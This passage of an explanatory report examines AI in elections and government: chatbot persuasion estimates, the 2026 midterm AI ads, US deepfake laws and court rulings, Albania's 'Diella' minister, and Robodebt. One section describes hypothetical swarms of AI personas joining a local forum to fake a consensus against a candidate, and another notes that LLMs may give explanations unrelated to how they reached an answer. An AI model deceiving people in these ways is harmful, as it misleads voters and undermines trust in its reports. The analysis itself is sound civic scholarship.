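where $N$ is the number of voters contacted, $r$ is the share who hold a conversation, $e$ is the resulting change in the probability of voting for the candidate, and $d$ is the share of that change left on election day.

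The reach can come from a real case. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters, and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). These are the group's own figures, but they are close to those of another firm in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, which had held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts. For the effect, take the 5 points from the pro-Carney chatbot, and assume that the conversations happen a month before the vote, so that a third of the effect remains. Then

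$$V = 1{,}100{,}000 \times 0.0091 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 167.$$

A voter who switches from the rival changes the margin by two votes, so the campaign gains at most about 330 votes on its rival. Trump won Wisconsin by about 29,000 votes in 2024. Overturning that margin would take about 870,000 conversations. To get that many at the same reply rate, the campaign would have to send 96 million texts in a state where 3.4 million people voted.

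Other assumptions give quite different answers.

| Scenario | Conversations | Effect on vote | Left on election day | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting a month before | 10,000 | 5 points | A third | 167 |
| Same, with an effect close to the US one | 10,000 | 2 points | A third | 67 |
| Texting on the last day | 10,000 | 5 points | All | 500 |
| Popular chatbot that leans to one side | 1,000,000 | 1 point | All | 10,000 |

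The first three rows probably overstate AI's effect. They are based on the assumptions that someone who answers a text is as attentive as a paid study participant and that the other side does nothing similar. Effects of that size would matter only in an extremely close race, such as the 2000 presidential race in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes.

The last row is hypothetical, but it is the most worrying. Hundreds of millions of people already use general chatbots each week, and some ask about politics, so nobody has to persuade them to start a conversation. If a third of Wisconsin's voters discussed the election with a chatbot that shifted their support by one percentage point, the margin could change by up to 20,000 votes. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could pass to the companies that build the models and decide which positions they will argue for. A ban on campaigns'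 use of AI would not cover these companies' chatbots.

Cost comparisons are even more sensitive to assumptions. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that winning a vote costs $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising. In their survey experiments, the two were about equally persuasive once people were exposed to them. They also spent about $200 on Meta's platforms advertising for real conversations, and got 55 conversations.

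Chen and colleagues assumed that advertising would keep only 1% of its measured effect in the real world, while chatbots would keep all of theirs. That 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they had surveyed, and the median was 14%. If advertising kept 14%, each vote it won would cost about $7. If chatbots also kept only 14%, each vote they won would cost several hundred dollars. The researchers acknowledge that they may be overstating the chatbot's effect, and they conclude that, for now, conventional advertising is much easier to scale up.

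### The elections of 2024

Predictions that AI would disrupt the 2024 elections were mostly wrong. People did try to use it, for example in a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. But Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from that year and found that about half were not meant to deceive anyone. They also argued that people could have made content similar to the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the political misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the major elections.

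This is good evidence against the forecasts of 2024, and somewhat weaker evidence about later elections. Researchers counted public fakes that journalists could collect. This method would miss private conversations with chatbots, which few campaigns offered at the time. According to NPR, Convos, the firm behind the Wisconsin assistant, worked on 10 campaigns in its first year and hoped to reach more than 100 in 2026.

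### Simulated crowds

All these experiments pair one voter with one persuader. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) focuses more on what voters think other voters believe. It describes "swarms" of AI agents that control many online personas, coordinate with each other and imitate the way people behave in groups. A swarm can join a community and make it look as if a consensus has formed there.

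Over several months, 60 AI personas could join a local forum with 400 regular members, discuss potholes and football, sometimes disagree with each other, and gradually become more critical of a candidate for mayor. No single post would have to be especially persuasive, because people take cues from what their neighbours seem to think. Older bots were easy to spot because they posted identical text, but these personas would each write differently and answer questions.

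The mechanism is plausible, but the paper is a warning and doesn't measure how many people a swarm would win over. Schroeder and colleagues say the outcome isn't predetermined. The closest precedent is Russia's use of covert Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election. In Nature Communications, Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) reported no meaningful relationship between Americans' exposure to those accounts and changes in their attitudes or voting. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans, who needed little persuading. AI personas might reach people who are easier to persuade, but they would have to get past whatever checks a platform makes on new accounts.

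A ban would be hard to apply to swarms of AI agents. The people who run them are often abroad and won't declare themselves, so a platform would have to tell agents from people. Banks already struggle to do that, even with visitors whose passwords and transaction histories they hold, while a forum usually has only an email address.

### Real recordings dismissed as fakes

Politicians can benefit from deepfakes without making any. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, a benefit that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a photograph of her rally near Detroit. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes elections and shrinking liars dividend* cites reporting that people dismissed real images from the Israel-Hamas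 war in the same way, and notes that lawyers have tried a "deepfake defense" in court.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a scandal "fake news". Participants read about or watched real scandals involving politicians, followed by an invented response. Politicians kept more support by making this claim than by apologising or staying silent, according to Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. The tactic worked with voters of both parties, but less well when there was video of the offence.

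That exception may be disappearing. The surveys date from 2020 to 2022, before most people had seen a convincing AI-made video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed participants video of a politician in one of two potential scandals, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Participants who saw the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability more highly than those who saw the apology did. Video no longer looks like a dependable safeguard, although the two studies measured different things and so don't prove that it has become weaker evidence.

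Fact-checking can remove the advantage, at least in an experiment, if someone can establish the truth. For some disputed recordings, experts have failed to reach a conclusion and detection software has proved unreliable, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes this election*. Keeping AI out of campaigns wouldn't solve this problem, because a politician caught on a genuine recording could still call it a deepfake and claim that whoever made it had broken the law.

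## Can the law keep AI-generated material out of election campaigns?

By June 2026, more than 30 US states had some law on AI-generated media in political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). These laws target realistic fakes of candidates, and most permit even those if they carry a label. No state stops campaigns from using AI to draft a speech or choose which doors to knock on.

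Congress has passed no law on AI-generated material in election campaigns. The Federal Election Commission confirmed in 2024 that its rule against fraudulent misrepresentation applies to AI, but that rule covers only people who falsely claim to speak for a campaign. The Federal Communications Commission restricts cloned voices in robocalls but not in television or online advertisements, according to *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker.

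### Bans and labels

The most common laws on AI in election campaigns require disclosure. California's AB 2355, for example, makes political committees add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". A few states go further and ban some deepfakes. Minnesota prohibits unauthorised deepfakes of candidates, even labelled ones, if the person spreading them means to injure the candidate or influence the election, as WashU Law's *Political Media* explains. Maryland's law also covers labelled deepfakes, and Texas bans some deepfakes within 30 days of an election. Many state laws apply only in the last 60 to 120 days before a vote.

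Some laws that appear to ban deepfakes in effect only require disclosure. Montana prohibits deepfakes of candidates and parties in the 60 days before voting starts, but a sponsor can still run one by stating clearly that AI has significantly edited the content and that it falsely appears authentic.

State laws may also leave out the most prominent races. Louisiana's statute of June 2026 excludes federal candidates, and Wisconsin's has a similar gap. When Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted AI videos of his challenger Rebecca Cooke, she sent him a letter demanding that he stop. She could accuse him only of violating the "spirit" of the state's deepfake law, according to Truthout's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*. He kept making AI videos, including some with an animated duck that sounded a lot like Cooke.

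### The First Amendment test

A US law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to pass strict scrutiny. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law restricts no more speech than that interest requires. Courts are even more hostile to viewpoint discrimination, in which a law favours one side of an argument.

The First Amendment also protects many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about having received military medals. States can still punish some kinds of harmful falsehood, such as fraud and defamation. But a politician who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

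Honest elections easily count as a compelling interest, so the dispute is usually about how much speech a law needs to restrict. Opponents of deepfake laws say that a candidate can answer a fake by exposing it. The best reply is that a fake released two days before the vote may reach many people who never hear the answer. That argument supports a short ban on convincing fakes better than it supports a law that covers parody or runs for months.

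Courts have been more tolerant of disclosure rules. The Supreme Court, for example, has upheld rules that require advertisements to name their sponsors. But Montana's label makes speakers declare that their own message is false, rather than identify themselves.

### California and Minnesota

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal. In September he signed several bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued.

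California's AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly spreading materially deceptive election content, starting 120 days before the vote. Parody videos needed a label in text at least as large as any other text in the video. Kohls, who challenged the law, said a label that size would fill his whole screen. Judge John Mendez suspended most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He found that it restricted speech by content and reached well beyond defamation, since it covered material merely likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. He also found that the state had less restrictive options, including answering false speech with more speech.

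AB 2655 would have required large online platforms to remove some deceptive election content and label more of it. The social network X and the video site Rumble joined the challenge. Mendez struck this law down too, but under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so he didn't need to decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

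A state legislature could try to fix the problem with AB 2839 by writing a narrower law, but it can't fix the problem with AB 2655, because only Congress can change Section 230. If other courts agree with Mendez, states can pursue the people who make deepfakes but can't make platforms take them down. The case didn't concern AB 2355, the labelling rule for political committees.

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared his video. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend the law while the case continued. She reasoned that Kohls was in no danger of prosecution, because the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and that Franson had waited too long to sue. Neither reason settles whether the ban is constitutional. X sued over the law in April 2025, relying on Section 230 and the First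 Amendment.

### The Montana order

Montana's law, Senate Bill 25, passed by wide margins in 2025. The following spring, a conservative group called Accountability in State Government sent voters mailers about three Republican candidates. The group had altered the candidates' pictures to show them holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons. All three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who sent a warning letter. In August he concluded that the mailers were satire, which the law exempts, and moved to dismiss the complaints.

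The group and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, had meanwhile sued, arguing that they could face the same treatment over their next mailers. Judge Susan Watters agreed that the threat was credible. One planned mailer showed a Democratic legislator picking a cowboy's pocket (Lutey, 2026, *Federal Judge Blocks Montana's AI Campaign Ad Law*).

On 16 September 2026 Watters issued a preliminary injunction that stops the attorney general and the commissioner from enforcing the law against Bartel and his group while the case continues. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) reports that Watters declined to block the law for anyone else in Montana, citing a recent Supreme Court ruling that limits such orders. The injunction is provisional, because Watters found only that the plaintiffs were likely to win.

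Watters objected mainly to the definition of a deepfake, which includes synthetic content made "with the intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party. A convincing fake of a candidate taking a bribe clearly meets that part of the definition, but an equally convincing fake of the same candidate pulling a child from a river doesn't. She considered this viewpoint discrimination. The definition also covers content meant to "otherwise deceive a voter", which could include the river rescue, but this didn't persuade her.

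If Montana deleted the words about reputation, its law would still restrict speech because of its content, so it would probably still face strict scrutiny. Courts can also block disclosure rules, even though these allow the speech to go ahead. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a case brought by a satirical website, a court permanently blocked a Hawaii law that Jones Walker describes as a disclosure law.

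### The 2026 midterms

While these cases continued, campaigns began using AI on a large scale. The best count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track US political advertising.

| Date of count | AI advertisements found | Spending behind them | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
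| 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 27% |
| 3 November (election day) | Nearly 300 | At least $187 million | A minority |

The project had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI advertisements for the whole 2024 cycle. By October 2026 it had found advertisements made at least partly with AI in 34 states. Republican candidates and their allies sponsored 81% of them, and in the final count over 90% of the spending supported Republicans. The project's co-director Travis Ridout attributes this to Republicans viewing the technology more favourably, according to UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads*.

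These figures estimate the total spending behind each advertisement, which is largely the cost of showing it, so most of the money did not go to AI companies. AI makes the pictures cheaper. Fred Davis, who makes campaign advertisements, said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). The average AI advertisement in the October count had about $620,000 behind it, so few of those campaigns would have paid $2 million for one scene. Some of these scenes probably exist only because AI made them affordable. Ridout points out that the lower cost also helps candidates with little money.

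The count is almost certainly too low. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that researchers follow news reports, search for advertisements with AI disclaimers, and watch for images that look synthetic. They could easily miss an unlabelled advertisement with a convincing AI-made street in the background. Labelled advertisements are easier to find, so the true share of AI advertisements with a label may be even lower than 27%.

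State laws had no visible effect on labelling. Ridout found that 29% of AI advertisements carried a label in states with laws on AI in campaigns, compared with 32% in states without them. This doesn't prove the laws failed, since some of the advertisements appeared before the laws took effect and others fell outside their scope. Tennessee's law, for example, covers only deepfakes that impersonate candidates. But some campaigns seem to have ignored laws that did apply, according to Boston 25 News' *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, ran an AI video of his opponent, Kathy Hochul, without the disclosure that state law requires. The state's Democratic Party filed a complaint in August.

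Enforcement is often too slow to matter before the vote. Colorado scheduled the first hearing under its disclosure law for 17 November, two weeks after the election. An informal request can work faster. In Mississippi, the attorney general asked the campaign of a Democratic Senate candidate to remove AI advertisements about his Republican opponent, and a video appeared to have been taken down that afternoon.

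Blakeman lost, as did many other Republicans supported by AI advertisements. Strategists quoted in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the advertisements had made little difference, partly because so many were absurd. That is plausible and fits the small effects of campaign advertising in general, but the election results alone can't confirm it, because nobody knows how these candidates would have done with ordinary advertisements.

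### Do labels change what viewers believe?

In August 2026 Michael Lee, a Republican state senator in North Carolina, released an advertisement about his Democratic opponent, Jessica Bichler, who owns a yoga studio. The ad showed an AI-generated Bichler twisting into positions no human body could hold. Its disclaimer read, "You guessed it! AI was definitely used to generate these silly video clips." Bichler told NPR that supporters still asked her how Lee had got into her studio and why she had agreed to be filmed.

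This is only an anecdote, and the viewers who understood the joke had no reason to contact her. But experiments also suggest that labels are a weak defence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people fake videos of someone admitting to wrongdoing. A specific warning that the video was fake reduced its influence but didn't eliminate it. Some people who believed the warning still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt.

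Labels may have even less effect on written arguments. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave Americans AI-written messages about public policy and told some participants that an AI was the author. Most of those participants believed the label, but it made little difference to how persuasive the messages were. That is reasonable, since an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, whereas a fake video is no evidence of what a candidate did.

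In a 2024 online experiment by Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University and colleagues, people rated candidates as less trustworthy and less appealing if their advertisements carried an AI disclaimer. In attack advertisements, the disclaimer hurt the attacker's reputation more than the target's. As many as 37% of the participants didn't remember seeing one.

This gives candidates a reason to omit the label or make it hard to notice. A National Republican Senatorial Committee video about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, showed the words "AI GENERATED" in small, faint type. His opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an AI video whose label appeared for only three seconds, according to UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*. A stricter rule could set a minimum size and duration, but California's size requirement for parody was among the provisions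 Kohls successfully challenged.

The experiment also helps the legal case against labels. Matthew Monforton, a lawyer for Bartel, said the whole point of Montana's disclaimer was to ensure that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze" for candidates who want to use AI. The bill's sponsor, Janet Ellis, answered such criticism by saying the law "just requires disclosure", according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a label that informs voters may also penalise the speaker, including one who used AI for something harmless, such as a picture of a handshake.

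### Officials as judges of political speech

Opponents of bans worry most about who would enforce them. An elected politician or a politician's appointee often decides whether a picture deceives voters or merely mocks a candidate. Newsom promised to outlaw a parody of a candidate from his own party. Mississippi's attorney general, who asked the Democrat to take down his advertisements, is a Republican. Paxton was attorney general of Texas while his campaign was running deepfakes of Talarico. These examples don't show that any of the officials misapplied the law, but each had an interest in how it applied to the other side.

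Montana also shows that speakers can lose time and money even when the official eventually agrees with them. Bartel's group spent months under threat of punishment before the commissioner accepted that its mailers were satire. Hansen reports in *Political complaints pointing to new AI law dropped* that, according to the group's lawsuit, the law allows civil fines and up to two years in prison. A small group with no lawyer might have given up after the warning letter.

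An editorial in the Jewish Exponent after the midterms accepts this argument against bans but still urges Congress to pass a narrow disclosure rule for altered depictions of identifiable candidates, with a fast procedure for correcting false material before the vote. Such a rule would require less judgement from officials, because they would have to decide whether a depiction was real, not whether its message was fair. They would still have to distinguish satire from deception, and the yoga advertisement suggests that viewers disagree about which is which.

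### What AI companies and platforms allow

The First Amendment restrains only governments, so private companies can refuse political material without passing a constitutional test. OpenAI barred the use of its services for political campaigns in 2024 and stopped users from generating images of real people, according to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024). Midjourney, an image generator, blocked pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump that year.

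Some of these limits have since loosened. In March 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT produce images of public figures, who could opt out, but its policies, as revised that October, still prohibited political campaigning. Anthropic used to forbid campaign content in general. In September 2025 it narrowed the rule to uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters.

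Such policies are hard to enforce because a request for a 30-second script about crime looks much the same whether it comes from a campaign or a film student. A campaign can also choose a more permissive company, or run an openly available model on its own computers. The nearly 300 advertisements in the final Wesleyan count suggest that campaigns had little trouble finding the tools they needed.

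Platforms are better placed to enforce rules, because advertisers have to submit and pay for each advertisement. Meta and Google both require political advertisers to disclose realistic AI content. Meta rejects advertisements that break this rule, and Google has removed one from a political action committee. X mostly leaves it to advertisers to follow the law. Meta, X and YouTube have also cut the safety teams they expanded after the 2020 election, and now rely more on automated checks. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook engineer, warns that someone can keep making small changes to a rejected post until a version gets through.

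Television stations have less freedom than websites to refuse political advertisements. Federal law forbids broadcasters to censor a candidate's own advertisements, so a station that recognises a deepfake in one generally still has to show it. Stations may refuse advertisements from outside groups.

Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertising in the European Union before a regulation on its transparency and targeting took full effect in October 2025. The regulation requires each paid political advertisement to carry a label showing who paid for it and whether it targets particular groups, and restricts the use of personal data to choose who sees it. Meta called the requirements unworkable, and Google complained that the definition of political advertising was too broad.

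The regulation's effect on these platforms goes well beyond that of any US deepfake law, though it was not about AI and didn't ban political advertising. A party can't pay Meta to show Europeans an AI-made attack advertisement or an ordinary video of its candidate speaking, but it can still post both for free. The withdrawal therefore keeps out only the AI material that someone would have paid to spread, and it also removes a way for little-known candidates to reach voters.

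Talarico tried a voluntary approach in Texas, ending his advertisements with the line "Made by humans, not A.I." He said he had previously tried to ban deepfakes through legislation. Many voters might like the slogan. In a survey by a foundation linked to a political consultants' trade body, 73% of respondents considered AI-generated images or video in campaign advertisements unacceptable. Talarico beat Paxton, though one race can't show whether the line helped.

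A "made by humans" label may spread more easily than an AI label, because candidates who avoid AI have a reason to say so, while those who use it have a reason to hide it. But nobody is required to check that the "made by humans" label is true. Campaigns might also disagree about what it means, because a chatbot could still have written the script for a video with human actors and a human narrator.

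## Should AI hold public office or make government decisions?

Government officials already rely on software, and AI could play three roles in their work. It could hold an office, such as minister, make a decision about a particular citizen, such as whether she has to repay a benefit, or advise the official who decides. A constitution can reserve offices for humans in one sentence. Deciding and advising are much harder to keep apart, since an official can accept every recommendation the AI makes.

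### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his cabinet and make all decisions on public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. Dawn's *Albania names AI generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025) quotes his promise that tenders would become "100-percent corruption-free".

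Diella's legal basis was thin. Two presidential decrees, one appointing Rama and the other his cabinet, gave Rama the added responsibility of setting up and running a "virtual minister". ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that Diella got no building, staff or budget, and that nobody named anyone legally responsible for its decisions. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made fraud easier, and suggested the programmer. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that Rama has also said the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, which is hard to reconcile with his original announcement.

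Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. On 8 October 2026 the court refused by a majority, mostly on procedural grounds. It found that the decrees addressed one person and laid down no general rule, and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over the powers of other institutions.

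In its full reasons, published on 9 November, the court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and found that the decrees never made it a member of the cabinet (Radio Nacional, *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*, 2026). The constitutional rules on who may be a minister therefore didn't apply. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down (*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026).

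The opposition lost the case because Albania legally has no AI minister. The judges added that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official or body that legally holds that power always remains responsible. They also called for a clear legal framework, human oversight, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

Diella seems to have made no decisions so far. ABC Color reports that a year after the appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and its designers had only just finished the technical specifications. The broadcaster DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role.

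Meanwhile, prosecutors began investigating AKSHI. They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the agency's director and deputy director face charges, though prosecutors had not indicted anyone by August, and that authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and nobody has found signs that anyone misused the platform. The case still damages Rama's argument for an incorruptible minister, because the people who would have set it up and maintained it are suspects in a corruption case.

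### Candidates who promised to obey a chatbot

Two men had already tried to bring AI into office through elections in 2024, each by standing as a candidate himself.

Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and said he would leave every decision to VIC, a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's technology. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that only a qualified elector may hold office, which rules out software. Local officials let the candidacy proceed because Miller, who was qualified, had filed the papers. OpenAI shut down his bot for breaking its rules on campaigning, and he built another. He received 327 votes in the August primary, about 3% of the total.

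In the British general election that July, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". An AI version of him talked to voters and gathered their ideas for policies, which a panel of local people would score. If elected, Endacott himself would have sat in Parliament and voted according to the outcome of this process. He came last with 179 votes.

Neither result is strong evidence of how voters would treat a serious AI candidate, since fringe candidates usually do badly. A rule that only humans may hold office had no effect on either campaign, because a human would have held the seat. Nor could anyone have forced Miller or Endacott to keep his promise once elected. Miller's supporters could only have voted him out if he had ignored VIC. It is also hard to see which law he would have broken by following it on everything, since politicians are free to take bad advice.

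### Robodebt

The worst documented harms from automated government so far have come from decisions about citizens. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt used computers to claim back welfare payments. It compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year, so the scheme divided that total by 26.

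Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job, and then claims benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. She reports all this correctly. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, which averaging turns into A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no job. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 (a simplified version of the real rules), the computer calculates a debt of

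$$D = 13 \times 0.5 \times \left(\frac{26{,}000}{26} - 200\right) = 5{,}200$$

Australian dollars, and she owes none of it. To clear her name, she had to find payslips that might be several years old.

In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money and added A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and heard evidence from the families of people who had killed themselves.

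Robodebt did not use machine learning. It averaged income using division that a clerk could do on paper, so a ban on AI in government would not have covered it unless the ban defined AI broadly enough to include nearly all software. A rule about the decision itself would have worked better, such as one barring the state from demanding money without evidence for the period in question, or one requiring a named official to be able to justify each debt. Australian law arguably already contained such a rule. The Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation, but the department went ahead.

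### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case did involve a program that learned from data. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials couldn't see why an application had scored highly.

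Most of the harm, however, came from what people did next. If parents couldn't document a small part of their own contribution to the fees, officials demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. They also treated whole groups of parents as probable fraudsters because of the childcare agency they used. A parliamentary committee described this in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", December 2020), and blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned a month later. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and owes each of them at least €30,000, a total of over €1.2 billion before any larger claims.

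A ban on machine learning would have removed the discriminatory score but not the rule about repaying everything, which officials and judges had read into the law and which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019.

### The case for keeping decisions human

Although humans did much of the damage in both countries, one argument for keeping them in charge is that they can be held accountable. An official who wrongs a citizen can be questioned in public, lose her job or go to prison, which gives her a reason to be careful, and software can't be punished in these ways. But a human chain of command doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held accountable. Australia's anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, and reversed that decision only in 2025.

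A citizen who wants to contest a decision also needs to know why the state made it, and a court needs to know in order to review it. With a large neural network, even the developers may be unable to say which facts drove a result, and an LLM asked to explain its answer may give a plausible account unrelated to how it produced that answer. People also invent reasons after the fact, but a judge can check an official's account against her notes and question her. Simple systems can also leave people without an explanation. Robodebt used a simple formula, but its letters didn't tell people that the agency was averaging their income.

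The argument from legitimacy is about whose authority a decision carries. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that an AI system has only the authority people lend it by delegating their judgement. Voters can renew a government's authority, and a government that fails can explain itself, apologise and reform, whereas an AI system depends on people to do all of that for it. One of their examples is the formula that set A-level grades in England in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed, and the government dropped it within days.

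The example doesn't quite support them. They say that the formula's opacity made its grades impossible to defend, but the exam regulator had published a long technical report on it, and students were angry partly because they understood that it marked good students down because earlier students at their schools had done badly. The government also apologised and changed course quickly, which is the kind of repair that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say AI systems lack. The episode does show that ministers kept their authority throughout, as the Albanian court would say they must.

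*The Digital Gorilla* proposes reserving certain matters, such as sentencing and asylum, for humans. Parts of this idea are old. A French law of 1978 forbids courts to base a ruling that involves judging someone's behaviour on an automated assessment of their personality. German administrative law has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017, but only where a statute permits them and the official would have had no discretion. Discretion seems a sensible test for what to reserve. A computer can work out a parking fine, but a sentence depends on how much weight to give remorse or a terrible childhood, which no formula settles. In asylum cases, establishing the facts often depends on whether the applicant is believable, and a mistake can send someone back to be tortured.

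EU data protection law has a more general version, a right not to face a significant decision made solely by automated means, with exceptions for contracts, consent and national legislation. The word "solely" left an obvious loophole, which the EU's Court of Justice narrowed in December 2023. In a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the court held that producing a score can itself count as the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

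Reserving sentencing for judges also doesn't settle what they may read. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial program's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, as long as the estimate didn't determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The defendant, Eric Loomis, couldn't find out how the program weighed his answers because its developer treated this as a trade secret.

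### Corruption, speed and consistency

Rama's main argument for Diella was that software would resist the pressures officials face in what he calls "a nation of cousins", where everyone has personal connections. A program gains nothing from taking a bribe or hiring a relative. But a common way to rig a tender is to write the requirements so that only one company can meet them, and a program that scores bids perfectly against those requirements will pick the same company. Whoever controls the requirements, the data or the program's instructions becomes the target for bribes. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, warns that Diella could open the way to corruption on a new scale. Diella has not yet judged any tenders, so nobody can test either claim.

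AI can look for corruption without deciding anything. For years, Brazil's federal audit court has used a program called Alice to scan tender documents for signs of irregularities, which auditors then follow up. A dishonest official can still ignore a warning, but doing so leaves a record.

The claims about speed are easier to believe. Rama credits AKSHI with saving citizens over €600 million and 7,000 years of queuing, according to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*. But the figures are his own, and he used them to defend an agency under investigation. They also cover putting government forms online, which mostly needs no AI. Brazil offers better evidence, since its courts' backlog shrank after they adopted AI, although judges still sign the decisions.

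Consistency may be the best argument for machines, and it is strongest in one of the areas that *The Digital Gorilla* would reserve for humans. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared American immigration judges who heard similar cases. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. That difference is hard to defend when an applicant's life may depend on the decision.

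Machines might also decide better on average. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a program on bail decisions in New York City and estimated that it could have reduced jailing by up to 42% without more defendants missing court or committing new offences. This was a simulation, and the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

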